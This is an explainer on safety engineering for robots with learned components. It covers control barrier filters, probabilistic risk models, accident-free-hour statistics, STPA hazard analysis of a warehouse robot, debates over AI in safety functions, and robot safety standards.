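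### Correcting each command

A separation rule makes the robot slow down or stop. A safety filter can also steer it around an obstacle so that it finishes the job. Many filters use a control barrier function, $h$, which assigns a number to every position of the robot. The number is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. In the simplest case, $h$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

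$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that engineers choose. The condition lets $h$ shrink, but more slowly the smaller it gets. With $\alpha$ = 1 per second, a robot 2 m from a wall may approach it at 2 m/s, and a robot half a meter away at only 0.5 m/s. A robot that always uses its full allowance still has $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$ left after $t$ seconds. This keeps getting smaller but never reaches zero, so the robot never touches the wall.

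If the policy proposes a command $u_{\text{policy}}$, the filter looks for the closest command $u$ that meets the condition:

$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The filter passes safe commands through unchanged. It doesn't depend on how the policy works, so engineers can add it to a vision-language-action (VLA) model without retraining and keep the same proof when they replace the model.

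The value of $\alpha$ has to suit the robot's brakes, because a robot that uses its full allowance must slow down at $\alpha$ times its speed. At 2 m/s with $\alpha$ = 1, this is 2 m/s², which the robot in the example can just manage. With $\alpha$ = 2, the condition would let it drive at 2 m/s until it was a meter from the wall and then require it to brake at 4 m/s².

People make the condition harder to satisfy because $h$ also shrinks when they move towards the robot. If someone walks towards it at 1.6 m/s and $\alpha$ is 1, the robot must have stopped by the time they are 1.6 m apart. At 1 m, it has to back away at at least 0.6 m/s, and if there is a shelf behind it, there may be no command that satisfies the condition. Engineers choose what the robot does then. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) carries out the policy's original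 command and records the event, so it gives no protection in some of the situations where it is needed most.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, put a filter of this type on a real arm. The arm ran π0.5, which they had fine-tuned on 430 obstacle-free demonstrations of putting a banana into a bowl. Two lidars and two stereo cameras recorded which parts of the workspace were occupied, and the software solved Poisson's equation in the free space between the objects. The solution is a smooth function that is zero on every surface and positive elsewhere, so it can serve as $h$ for clutter of any shape.

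The filter checks many points on the arm and on whatever it is holding. Wilkinson and colleagues enlarge the obstacles by the spacing between these points, so that the arm can't hit something that fits between two of them. The policy computes a new plan 10 times a second, the map updates 40 times a second and the filter runs 150 times a second, so the arm can respond to a person before the policy computes a new plan.

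The need for fast updates limits how detailed the map can be. With a grid of 1 cm cubes across the whole workspace, each update took 262 ms, long enough for a person to walk 42 cm. Using 1 cm cubes only around the task and 3 cm cubes elsewhere cut the time to 8.5 ms.

The arm picked up the banana both with and without the filter, but it knocked into several objects on the way only when the filter was off. In another run, a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way while the arm completed the task twice, and $h$ stayed positive throughout. These runs show the method is fast enough for real hardware, but there are too few to estimate a failure rate.

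The simulated tests are larger, with 1,600 attempts per method. VLSA, the earlier filter in the table, protects only the end of the arm and models one obstacle at a time.

| | No filter | VLSA | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts without a collision | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |
| Tasks completed | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
| Tasks completed without a collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as VLSA but completed fewer tasks. In one group of tasks, it completed 39.0%, compared with 49.5% for the policy without a filter. The policy sometimes kept reaching for an object that the filter prevented it from touching. Neither program could make a new plan.

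VLPSA had collisions in almost 9% of attempts, even though the simulated sensors had no noise and the method comes with a proof. Wilkinson and colleagues give three causes, each of which violates an assumption of the proof. The sensors never observed some obstacles, objects slipped in the gripper after the software had recorded their position, and contacts in the simulator sometimes stopped the arm from following its commands.

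### When perception misses the person

The filter computes $h$ from its map of the surroundings. If the sensors miss a person 0.5 m away and the nearest object on the map is a shelf 3 m away, the filter uses $h$ = 3 and lets the robot drive at full speed. Every command satisfies the condition, so the proof correctly guarantees that the robot will never hit the shelf, but the guarantee doesn't cover the person, who isn't on the map.

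The protection a filter provides therefore depends on how it identifies obstacles. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that earlier filters used a vision-language model for this, which was too slow to repeat during the task, so they couldn't track moving objects. Its method finds the object that the VLA is about to approach and treats everything else as an obstacle. Agarwal's filter still uses a model to identify one hazard at the start, then tracks that hazard from image to image. If the model identifies a glass on the table as the hazard, the filter won't protect someone's hand reaching past it.

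A map of occupied space, as in VLPSA, doesn't require recognizing objects, since a hand takes up space whether or not a network labels it. However, the robot arm has to touch its target, so Wilkinson and colleagues use an object detector to erase the target from the map. A person's hand reaching for the same target could be partly erased with it.

The proof for Agarwal's filter requires a hazard that doesn't move, exact measurements, a safe starting position and commands that adjust continuously. The real system meets none of these conditions fully, so he treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result. A small physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but with only 16 attempts, the true contact rate with the filter could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 46%.

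The function $h$ can be a learned model. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) describes a mobile robot that uses a learned control barrier to choose safe commands as it moves among workers. Learning $h$ is useful when nobody can write down a formula for the safe region, but the proof then also requires verifying that the network's output has the required properties everywhere the robot might go.

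### Calculating the risk from a model

Since no detector finds every person, engineers can use probabilistic model checking to work out how much harm a given miss rate would cause in a simplified model of the system. They describe the system as a set of states with a probability for each change between them, and a program computes the exact probability of reaching a dangerous state. The program accounts for every possible sequence of events in the model, while a simulation samples only some of them.

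Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a robot that shines ultraviolet light on strawberry plants at night to control mildew (*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*). The light harms human eyes. An earlier hazard study found that the risk is highest at the end of a row, when the robot moves to the next one and someone approaches from the side.

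The model consists of three state machines, which all advance with the ticks of a shared clock:

- The person is out of range, in a green zone more than 7 m from the robot, in a yellow zone between 3 and 7 m, or in a red zone within 3 m.
- The robot is treating a row, moving between rows, or paused because of a detection.
- The detector has found nobody, someone in the green zone, or someone in the yellow zone.

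The researchers counted an injury whenever the person was in the red zone while the robot was moving between rows. This measure is cautious, since real harm also depends on how long the exposure lasts. They then varied the detector and the person's behavior. A normal detector had a 40% chance of finding a person in the green zone and 70% in the yellow zone, while a high-performance one had a 99% chance in both. Better warnings would make people less likely to keep approaching. An aware person had a 50% chance of moving from one zone to the next, falling to 30% for the last step into the red zone. A curious person ignored all warnings and always kept going.

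Without a working detector, the probability of injury was above 10%. The normal detector reduced the risk about tenfold and the high-performance one about a hundredfold. Greater awareness also reduced the risk, but not to an acceptable level on its own. This favors the detector for a farmer who can afford only one improvement. The detector also protects visitors and children who don't understand the warnings.

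The hundredfold figure shows why a full model is useful. A person must pass through two zones. If a detector independently missed 1% of people in each zone, it would miss only one in 10,000 in both. The reduction in the model is much smaller, perhaps because a person can reach the next zone before the robot reacts to a detection.

Adam and colleagues assumed all of these probabilities in order to compare designs at an early stage. They didn't measure them on a robot or observe how people behave around one. The model also treats the two chances of detection as independent, although when one fails, the other often does too. The comparison between detectors and warnings is therefore more trustworthy than any single probability. The researchers match the tenfold and hundredfold reductions to SIL 1 and SIL 2, but this describes how much risk reduction a design would need to deliver, and someone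 still has to show that a real detector delivers it.

### What accident-free hours can show

Testing the finished robot avoids having to guess the probabilities. If each trial has a probability $p$ of an accident and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without an accident is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

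If the true probability were any higher, such an accident-free record would occur less than 5% of the time. The same rule applies to hours of operation if accidents happen at a constant rate.

Monarch, a California company that made self-driving electric tractors, reported in June 2022 that its tractors had worked more than 1,300 hours with no accidents, injuries or close calls. Agri-Pulse published the figure in its coverage of the company's failed attempt to change the state's rules on driverless tractors. Dividing 3 by 1,300 gives an upper bound on the accident rate of about one per 430 hours. The record is therefore consistent with two accidents a year for a tractor that works 1,000 hours a year. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,300 hours is too little data to show this.

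The 1,300-hour record is also weaker than it looks. Two months earlier, *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2022) had put Monarch's autonomous operation at 590 hours, so a person may have been driving for part of the 1,300. Inspectors from California's workplace safety agency, where Berg worked, visited a test field and found that workers had been removed from it. Hours in an empty field can't show whether a tractor avoids people. Monarch also counted 40,498 detections of people without an injury, but that number leaves out anyone the tractor failed to detect and may count the same person many times.

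Berg concluded that there was too little data to show that the tractor was as safe as one with a driver, and the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board agreed. Later reports are consistent with their caution. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This startup was supposed to revolutionize California's wine industry* (2026), one of the first users said that his tractors veered off course, damaged his vines and were "quite dangerous". Another grower had heard that they bumped into things and didn't stop fast enough. These individual accounts don't give an accident rate, but 1,300 clean hours couldn't have ruled out such problems.

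Showing that robots meet a target of one accident per million hours would require about three million hours without an accident. The 500 Amazon robots that run the FAR-1 model would each have to work around the clock for 250 days to reach that total. A single accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, even if that accident was bad luck.

Other makers have longer records. Precision Farming Dealer (2022) quotes a letter from an industry association that says one company's farm machines have operated safely for over 10,000 hours, which would give a bound of about one accident per 3,300 hours. The letter also says that driverless mining trucks have covered 90 million miles without a "system-related" injury that caused someone to miss work. That gives a bound of one per 30 million miles, but only for injuries of this kind. Mines can also control who goes near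 the trucks far more easily than a farm or a delivery company can.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that future work will resemble them, much as conformal calibration does for alarms. Monarch's trial took place at only two vineyards, and a second hour among the same vines on the same dry afternoon adds little new evidence. Berg mentions dust, condensation on the lenses and extreme temperatures as conditions that could affect the sensors. If condensation occurs in 1% of working hours, only 13 of 1,300 hours would involve wet lenses, and the bound for those conditions would be about one accident every four hours. Stavros Vougioukas, an agricultural engineer quoted by Agri-Pulse, expects some kinds of accident to appear only after many machines have worked for a long time in varied conditions.

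Operating hours from an old model may also not count towards a retrained one. A company that replaced its model every month would need about 4,200 robots working day and night to collect three million hours on each version. This is a strong reason to keep the safety function separate from the learned policy, so that the safety function's record carries over when the policy changes.

Testing one part of the problem at a time takes much less work. Suppose a tractor meets a person once every 100 hours and fails to stop for one person in 10,000. It will hit someone about once per million hours. To show that the miss rate is this low, a test team needs 30,000 encounters without a failure. That would take three million hours in normal operation, but only 500 hours with dummies and one encounter a minute. The team would have to measure separately how often tractors meet people, and the dummies would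 have to crouch, lie down and step out from behind the vines as often as real workers do.

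## Hazard analysis and the choice of what AI may control

Before a test team can stage encounters with dummies, engineers use hazard analysis to work out which encounters could cause harm. For robots with learned parts, the analysis must find dangers even when nothing has broken. Its results also bear on a dispute over whether learned models should have any part in a robot's safety functions.

### Why a list of faults is not enough

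Traditional hazard analysis focuses on component failures. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list each component, the ways it can fail and the consequences of each failure. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods suit machines whose accidents begin with a failed part, such as a worn brake or a stuck relay.

A learned model can cause an accident even when every part works as designed. For example, a neural network may label a crouching worker as a pallet while the camera and processor are working correctly. Negri (2026), who heads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, presented this problem in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* at an MIT workshop in March. In his view, classical safety standards assume that engineers can specify a machine's behavior completely at design time,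 list its possible faults, and validate it once. He thinks none of these assumptions holds for AI robots in fleets of a million or more.

Negri used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands and their causes. Engineers begin by drawing the system as a control structure. In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) teach people to identify a controller, its control actions, the process it controls, and the feedback it receives. Their exercise concerns outages in online services, but the same four elements apply equally well to a robot. The navigation software is a controller, "stop" is one of its control actions, the moving robot is the controlled process, and the sensor readings are feedback.

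For each command, the engineers then work out when it would be dangerous to withhold it, to give it at all, to give it too early or too late, or to apply it for too long or too short a time. They look for causes only after this step, and a broken part is one of many possible causes.

### Amazon's analysis of a warehouse robot

Negri's example is an autonomous mobile robot that carries shelves of goods to picking stations, day and night, on a floor it shares with people. It drives at up to 2 m/s. A lidar scans all around it 30 times a second, a depth camera faces forward, and a neural network combines their data. He assumed a basic design that can't detect unfamiliar inputs or gradual changes, with safety logic that can only let the robot continue or stop it completely. He didn't present it as any particular robot in Amazon's fleet.

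The analysis starts with three losses to prevent: an injured or killed worker, damage to the building or equipment, and lost working time. Three hazards could lead to these losses. The robot could be too close to a person, moving fast near a person, or either in a restricted zone or unable to move. Under the third hazard, a robot that stops for no reason also counts as a problem.

Each hazard leads to a constraint. For example, the robot must not exceed 1 m/s within 2 m of a person, or 0.5 m/s within 1 m. These limits may be too generous, because a robot just over 2 m away may still be driving at full speed. With the brakes assumed in the last section, it would need about 2.7 m to stop before reaching someone walking towards it.

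Negri then identified nine unsafe commands, including these six:

| Command | What goes wrong | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Missing | A person is within braking distance |
| Stop | Too late | A person is within braking distance, and the software is overloaded |
| Stop | Lasts too long | Nobody is there, but the network has misidentified an object |
| Resume moving | Too soon | A person is still 0.8 m away, but the network's confidence has recovered |
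| Slow down | Too little | A person is within 2 m, and the robot slows only to 1.5 m/s |
| Change route | Missing | The path enters a restricted zone, and the map is out of date |

The analysis looks at the situation as well as the command because a normally harmless command, such as "resume", can be dangerous when a person is nearby. The network's confidence may well have recovered, but that isn't evidence that the person has left, so the robot needs a separate rule about distance.

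Negri lists nine possible causes. Three are equipment or radio problems that a list of faults might also have included: a weakening lidar signal, a drifting motion sensor, and interference that blocks an emergency stop. In the other six, nothing has broken. For example, workers wear yellow vests that the training data didn't cover, or another robot blocks the lidar's view for 67 ms, about two scans, as somebody steps out.

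### Lighting that changes over three months

In one scenario, the color temperature of the warehouse lighting shifts from 4,000 to 5,500 kelvin, which makes the light bluer. Over three months, the network's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7%, so its error rate more than quadruples, from 1.8% to 8.3%.

The robot can stay within its stated operating conditions throughout, because they specify fluorescent and LED lighting with a brightness of 1,000 to 10,000 lux but do not limit its color. Hardware checks find no fault because the camera works, and the operator receives only periodic logs. Eventually the network fails to detect a person, or labels the person as something else with high confidence, and the robot receives no command to stop.

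Negri derived several requirements that apply here. The perception system must detect at least 98% of hazards across all operating conditions. If the robot detects drift, it must slow to 0.5 m/s within two seconds. If a safety indicator worsens by more than 5%, staff must investigate within 24 hours.

The 5% threshold would trigger late in this scenario. If accuracy falls at a steady rate and hazard detection falls with it, the robot drops below the 98% floor within three days but takes about ten weeks to lose five percentage points. By then, the network makes nearly four times as many errors as it did at the start. A smaller threshold would help, as would an alarm tied directly to the 98% floor.

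Someone also has to measure the detection rate. A robot that misses a person doesn't record the miss, so nobody can calculate the rate from its logs. A warehouse could have staff label a sample of images every week, or drive a robot past a dummy at the start of each shift. Otherwise the only evidence is indirect, such as disagreement between the lidar and the camera, or images that differ from the training data. Comparing each day's images with the previous day's wouldn't work, because the light changes too little from one day to the next.

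### A fleet that outgrows its design

In another scenario, a warehouse designed for 20 robots expands to 50, and the software's delay rises from 22 to 180 ms. Negri doesn't explain why the delay rises, but robots in a crowded area have more moving objects to track and may share a busier radio network. Every robot works properly on its own, but the stop command comes too late, and a robot moving at 2 m/s travels an extra 32 cm before it starts to brake.

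The robot must issue a stop within 100 ms of detecting a person in 95% of cases, and never take longer than 150 ms. Negri lists this requirement as already met by the original design because of its dedicated real-time hardware, but in his own scenario the same design takes 180 ms.

Enforcing the operating conditions would rule out this exact case, since they allow at most 40 robots in a zone. But 40 is twice the number in the original design. If the delay grew linearly between his two figures, it would pass 100 ms at about 35 robots and reach 127 ms at 40. Real systems often slow down abruptly near their capacity, so only a test with 40 robots would show whether the limit is low enough.

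Limiting the fleet's size wouldn't remove every delay of this kind. In a related scenario with just 8 robots and 15 people, the total delay reaches 116 ms, though each component stays within its own specification. A supplier's components could therefore all pass their individual tests and still make up a robot that reacts too slowly.

### The proposed supervisor

Negri's remedy is a supervisor, a new layer of software between the human operator and the robot's navigation system. It has three components. A monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs, drift, delays and failing sensors. A predictor uses a virtual model of the robot to estimate the immediate risk. A decision engine then chooses a response. Negri lists three responses (changing the operating mode, reducing speed and making an emergency stop) but also refers to four levels of response.

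Graduated responses make caution less disruptive. In the lighting scenario, the old design could only continue at full speed or shut down the floor. The supervisor could keep the robots working at 0.5 m/s, where the brakes in the earlier example stop a robot within about 6 cm once they engage. Slowing down may take two seconds, which is harmless when the cause develops over three months but too long when the unfamiliar input is a worker in a yellow vest, because a robot at full speed can cover up to 4 m in that time.

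The supervisor also changes how emergency stops reach the robot. If the robot does not acknowledge a safety command within 10 ms, the supervisor resends it, up to three times. This protects against brief interference. Interference that lasts a second would block all four attempts, so the robot also needs to stop by itself when it loses the radio link. No radio protocol can meet Negri's target of delivering 100% of these commands within 50 ms.

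A supervisor can itself create a hazard, for example by stopping a robot in someone's way. Negri's criteria account for this by requiring that at least 95% of interventions succeed and fewer than 2% create a new hazard.

All of these numbers are targets. When Negri says that the design satisfies all eight requirements, he means that it includes a component to address each one. In March 2026, the analysis, design and simulation were still in progress, and Amazon had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with 10 robots or a six-month trial with 120. Even if the pilot robots ran around the clock for a total of 7,200 hours without an accident, we could only conclude that accidents happen less than about once per 2,400 hours. The longer trial could lower that limit to one per 175,000 hours.

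### The other 2%

Negri proposes checking the 98% detection target in 50,000 simulated scenarios, so a robot could miss the hazard in 1,000 of them and still pass.

The target does not specify which 1,000. If crouching workers appeared in fewer than 2% of the scenarios, a network could miss all of them and still meet the target. A safer target would set a minimum for each kind of situation, and a higher one where a miss is more likely to injure someone.

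When the network misses a person, the robot's other safeguards may not catch the mistake. The supervisor's monitor may slow the robot if the image looks unusual, but a confident mistake in an ordinary scene would not trigger the monitor. A simple proximity check can still stop the robot if the check reads distances directly from the lidar, but not if it uses the network's picture of the surroundings, which leaves out the missed person.

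If robots in a zone encounter someone in their way 2,000 times a day, a 2% miss rate means 40 misses a day. Most would end harmlessly because the person steps aside, but no company could rely on that. If an independent check misses one person in 1,000, both systems would miss the same person about once every 25 days, and more often if they share a weakness, such as a blind spot behind a passing robot. A 98% detection rate may therefore be a reasonable target for a network that helps a robot plan its route, but it's far too low for the only component that can trigger a stop.

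### The case for keeping AI out

Some safety specialists conclude that a learned model should never decide when a robot stops. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* accepts AI for navigation and routing but calls for a separate safety layer that follows "defined, verifiable logic rather than probabilistic judgment". The article compares a neural network's mistakes to a chatbot's invented facts, although in a warehouse the mistake may steer a 3,000-pound vehicle.

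This position's strength is that people can check the safety layer. A certified laser scanner measures a distance, and a short program compares it with a limit. Engineers can check every branch of that program and arrange the circuit so that a cut wire or dead power supply applies the brakes. The layer has no training data to go out of date, and its safety record stays valid when the company retrains the policy.

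Testing can't easily show that a learned model is reliable enough for a safety system. Food Logistics' *Context-Aware Safety*, which presents the views of the safety-controls company FORT Robotics, says engineers traditionally excluded AI from safety systems because existing analysis methods can't handle its unpredictability. It adds that you can't "test your way to safety" when the combinations of behavior and surroundings are unlimited.

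### When a stop makes things worse

Agility Robotics' experience with its Digit humanoid is the best argument on the other side. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes how Digit started with only a remote emergency stop, then got a safety controller outside the robot. Digit fell over if it lost contact with that controller, which created a new danger. The company next put a safety controller on board and added a controlled stop, which brings the robot to rest before the power goes off. That still wasn't enough to protect people nearby, so every Digit in service works behind barriers.

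Barriers limit what a robot can do. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says that a warehouse can't put 150 robots behind their own plexiglass walls. The company's next model, Digit 5, is meant to work without barriers, but it weighs 129 kg, so a fall could seriously injure someone.

Digit 5 therefore must detect where people are before it selects how to stop. If someone is at a distance, it can move aside or wait. If the person comes very close, it can fold its legs and sit down, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. A simple scanner could trigger one fixed response, but it can't distinguish a person from a cart, and the robot would get little work done if it sat down for every passing cart.

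This is a convincing reason to avoid legs on flat warehouse floors. Dexmate, a company covered in Mint's report on humanoids, puts long arms on a heavy wheeled base. Its co-founder says the robot won't fall, and a robot that can't fall can use a plain stop. A wheeled base doesn't help with stairs, though, and it doesn't prevent needless stops when a machine's sensors can't interpret what they detect.

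Agility also accepts part of the opposing case by using a separate safety controller. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* says this controller triggers the robot's response when someone gets too close. The controller in an earlier Digit met performance level d, which heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* defines as a 0.00001% to 0.0001% probability of dangerous failure per hour, or one dangerous failure in 1 to 10 million hours.

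That figure covers failures of the controller, not people whom the sensors never detect, so it isn't comparable with a miss rate such as 2% of encounters. A controller of this kind could run for a million hours without a fault and still not respond to a worker whom the learned detector had missed. Separating the controller from the AI makes the response dependable, but detection still depends on how well the network performs.

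Agility's answer is to measure how often the detector fails, find out why, and keep checking it after deployment for problems such as drift. It also plans extra safety layers. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that FORT will supply a handheld stop control and systems that give Digit information from beyond its own sensors. A stop control helps only if somebody is watching the right robot, which is unlikely in a fleet of 500. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told The Star (2025), in *How Agility Robotics uses artificial intelligence*, that humanoid safety is a problem AI alone "doesn't immediately solve".

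### Cameras that switch off a forklift's protection

In June, Nvidia launched Halos for Robotics, which combines a computer, safety software and an inspection service for robots that work near people (Nvidia, 2026). Digit 5 will use Halos to detect people with the robot's own sensors. Another Halos application uses cameras mounted around the building and gives AI a more controversial role.

The application is for driverless forklifts that load trailers. According to Nvidia, a forklift's onboard sensors can mistake the cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, which makes the forklift crawl or stop. The external cameras check whether anyone is in the loading area. If nobody is, the system mutes the forklift's safety functions so that it can work at full speed. When a worker enters, the system turns the safety functions back on.

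According to Nvidia's *Integration Guide*, the system mutes the forklift's protection if the forklift is in the trailer, the count of people in the trailer is zero, and nobody is in the restricted area outside. The software adds one to the count when the cameras detect a person crossing a virtual line into the trailer, and subtracts one when a person crosses back.

A single missed entry would leave the count at zero with somebody inside. If two people walked in close together and the cameras counted one, the count would return to zero when either left, and the other would be in a trailer with a forklift whose protection was off. Several cameras make such errors less likely, and the restricted area outside gives the system another chance to detect people on their way in.

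Nvidia built in safeguards against technical faults. A monitor checks for blocked cameras and unfamiliar images, and its alarm restores the forklift's onboard protection. After a serious fault, the reference software keeps the protection on until an external controller requests a release and the software confirms that the fault has cleared. The decision logic can run on a separate part of the chip that Nvidia designed for safety work. These safeguards don't correct a wrong count made from clear images, because reliable hardware will apply the same rule to the wrong number.

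The software also passes on an event only if it reaches a high confidence threshold. This makes sense for evidence that an area is empty, but when the evidence is that someone has entered, a high threshold reduces needless stops at the risk of discarding an uncertain detection of a real person. Companies can change these settings, and Nvidia's *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)* leaves the final logic to whoever installs the system, so two sites using Halos may have very different protection.

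The product is also unfinished. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for version 1.3 warn against using some of its features in production. One new monitor checks whether the perception software is working properly. When it finds a fault, the system logs new events but doesn't act on them or command a safe state. If the forklift's protection were already off, the system might then fail to respond when a worker entered, unless another check intervened. Nvidia states that it hasn't validated this behavior for safety use, and the monitor is optional. Nvidia's *Robotics Safety* describes the trailer application as a "safety concept" inspected by the certification company TÜV Rheinland, but that inspection doesn't establish a record of safe use.

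Engineers can settle the dispute more easily case by case if they look at what the AI can change. A learned detector that can only trigger extra stops leaves the existing protection in place when it misses someone. Its main danger is an unnecessary stop, which is minor for a wheeled robot but serious for a walking one. A detector that can mute a scanner removes protection when it misses someone, so it needs much stronger evidence that it is reliable. Digit 5 is more like the forklift than it may seem, because its detector is meant to replace the physical barrier.

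### Who gains from each answer

Agility's business depends heavily on robots that can work without cages. According to Claims Journal, the company had about $1.8 million in revenue and a $140 million operating loss in 2025, and it plans to go public at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Its $300 million in orders will be hard to expand if every robot needs its own enclosure. The company also reports over 65,000 hours of operation, but its earlier robots worked behind barriers, so those hours are poor evidence of how well Digit 5 will detect people.

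Nvidia sells the computer that runs the AI, leads work on two of the relevant standards, and operates a laboratory that inspects whether customers have integrated Halos correctly. The laboratory has outside accreditation for its competence and impartiality, but customers should still treat its inspection as preparation for the final certificate, which an independent body has to issue.

A ban on AI in safety functions would benefit companies that sell certified scanners, stop controls and robots with conventional protection. FORT could profit with or without a ban, because it sells independent safety controls but also promotes safety systems that respond to context and is developing applications with Halos.

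### Joining the analysis to evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It links each danger in the hazard analysis to a claim that the design controls it, and each claim to test results. Velagapudi says the Nvidia computer in Digit 5 is part of the safety case Agility is still building. For cars, Nvidia offers a framework that turns measured performance indicators into such evidence, though the company acknowledges difficulties, including unrealistic simulations and errors that build up across a chain of automated tools.

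As an illustration, suppose a grower wants to run a driverless sprayer in an orchard while people are pruning there. The main claim might be that the sprayer won't hit a worker on foot in daylight at speeds of up to 1 m/s. STPA supplies ways in which that claim could turn out to be false:

| Unsafe command | Claim | Evidence | When to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop, because branches hide the worker | The detector misses fewer than 1 worker in 1,000 | 3,000 varied trials with standing, crouching and lying dummies, none missed | After retraining, and as the leaves grow |
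| Stop too late | The sprayer stops within the distance at which it detects people | Braking tests on the steepest wet grass with a full tank | After changes to the tires, brakes or load |
| Restart too soon | The sprayer restarts only after someone has checked the row | Attempts to restart it with a dummy still in front | After any software change |
| No stop, because dust covers the lens | The sprayer stops if the lens is too dirty | Trials with increasing amounts of dust | After changes to the camera or its cover |

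The table lets a reviewer trace a weak claim to a missing test. For example, if the team had tested the brakes only with an empty tank, the results would be weak evidence of how well a full sprayer brakes.

It also connects the tests to the risk in use. At one encounter every 100 hours, as in the earlier tractor example, the sprayer would fail to detect a worker about once every 100,000 hours. The grower and the manufacturer have to decide beforehand whether that rate is acceptable. If it isn't, they could add a bumper that cuts the drive on contact, lower the speed, or keep people out of the rows during spraying.

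Suppose the team ran its dummy trials in April, when the branches were nearly bare. By July, leaves hide much more of a worker's body, so the trials no longer support the first claim in the table, even though the sprayer hasn't changed. Amazon's accuracy figure stopped holding in the same way when the light changed. Until the team repeats the trials with the branches in full leaf, the sprayer should work only in rows without people.

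## Standards and official approval before deployment

The maker of the orchard sprayer could write its safety case without showing it to anyone, but customers, insurers and governments often want somebody else to check a machine before it is deployed, usually against a published standard. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but even voluntary standards matter in lawsuits. Shutske, a farm-safety researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told California officials that lawyers on either side often turn to them first.

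### What a certificate covers

To use a certificate, a buyer needs to know which part the assessor examined, against which standard, and which site and software version the result applies to. For example, the performance level of the earlier Digit's safety controller applies only to that controller. It doesn't show whether the robot's walking policy works on a wet floor, or whether a particular warehouse's aisles are wide enough. TÜV Rheinland inspected a safety concept for Nvidia's trailer application, so a warehouse would still have to show that its own cameras cover the whole loading area.

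Who did the checking also matters. Manufacturers often declare that their own machines meet the standards. They know the machines best, but they also want to sell them. A testing company is more independent, though the manufacturer usually pays its fee. A government agency can refuse permission, but it may have few staff who understand the technology.

### Performance levels

A performance level rates how dependably a safety function works, on a scale from a (lowest) to e (highest). Engineers choose the level a machine needs by asking how badly it could injure someone, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could get out of the way. A heavy truck that works among people all day needs level d if they can usually step aside and level e if they can't.

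The engineers then have to show that the design reaches that level. They look at how long its components last, whether it has a second channel that still works when the first one breaks, and how many faults it detects by itself.

The failure rate for level d, which is in the same range as the SIL 2 on Proteus's certificate, is low for a single robot but adds up in a large fleet. Among 500 robots that run day and night, it means between one dangerous failure every two years or so and four a year. Such a failure injures someone only if a person gets in the robot's way before anybody discovers the fault.

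### Standards for each kind of machine

| Standard | Machines | Who has to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless trucks, including forklifts and many AMRs | Manufacturers, and whoever prepares the site |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robot arms | Manufacturers (Part 1) and whoever builds the cell (Part 2) |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots, with or without an arm | Manufacturers (Part 1) and whoever deploys them (Part 2) |
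| ISO 18497 | Automated farm machines | Manufacturers |
| ISO 25785-1 (planned) | Robots that must balance | Manufacturers |

ISO 3691-4 requires driverless trucks to detect people and specifies a test with plain cylinders, one lying across the truck's path and a thinner one standing upright like a leg. Cylinders suit a laser scanner, which responds to any solid object of that size, but they are a poor test of a neural network that recognizes people in camera images, because its response to a cylinder may not match its response to a person. It could detect the cylinders and still miss a worker in an unfamiliar yellow vest. A truck that relies on a learned detector also needs tests with varied clothing, postures and lighting.

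ISO 10218 treats the robot arm and its application separately because an arm that is harmless when it holds a sponge may be dangerous when it holds a knife. The 2025 edition includes rules on contact between robots and people that used to be in a separate document. It refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, since no arm is safe to work beside in every job. A company that changes the gripper or the goods therefore has to reassess the cell's safety, even if the arm's paperwork is still valid.

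The 2018 edition of ISO 18497 requires a farm machine to have a perception system that can detect people and other obstacles. Before each movement, the machine must make sure that its hazard zone is clear. If something enters the zone later, the machine must give an alarm and go into a safe state. But Kernazitskas (2022) points out in *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation* that the standard sets general principles and no specific benchmarks. A tractor that misses one person in 100 has a system "capable of detecting" people, as does one that misses one in 10,000. A 2024 edition has replaced the 2018 one and includes a part on how to verify such machines.

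Older standards don't fit balancing robots well because they largely assume that a machine becomes safe when its power goes off. According to EHS Today, mature standards for humanoids will probably take years, and many humanoids in pilot programs work without them. Manufacturers can certify a humanoid's safety controller or emergency stop, but until ISO 25785-1 is finished, they have no dedicated standard for showing that the whole robot can stop without falling on someone.

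### Checking the site

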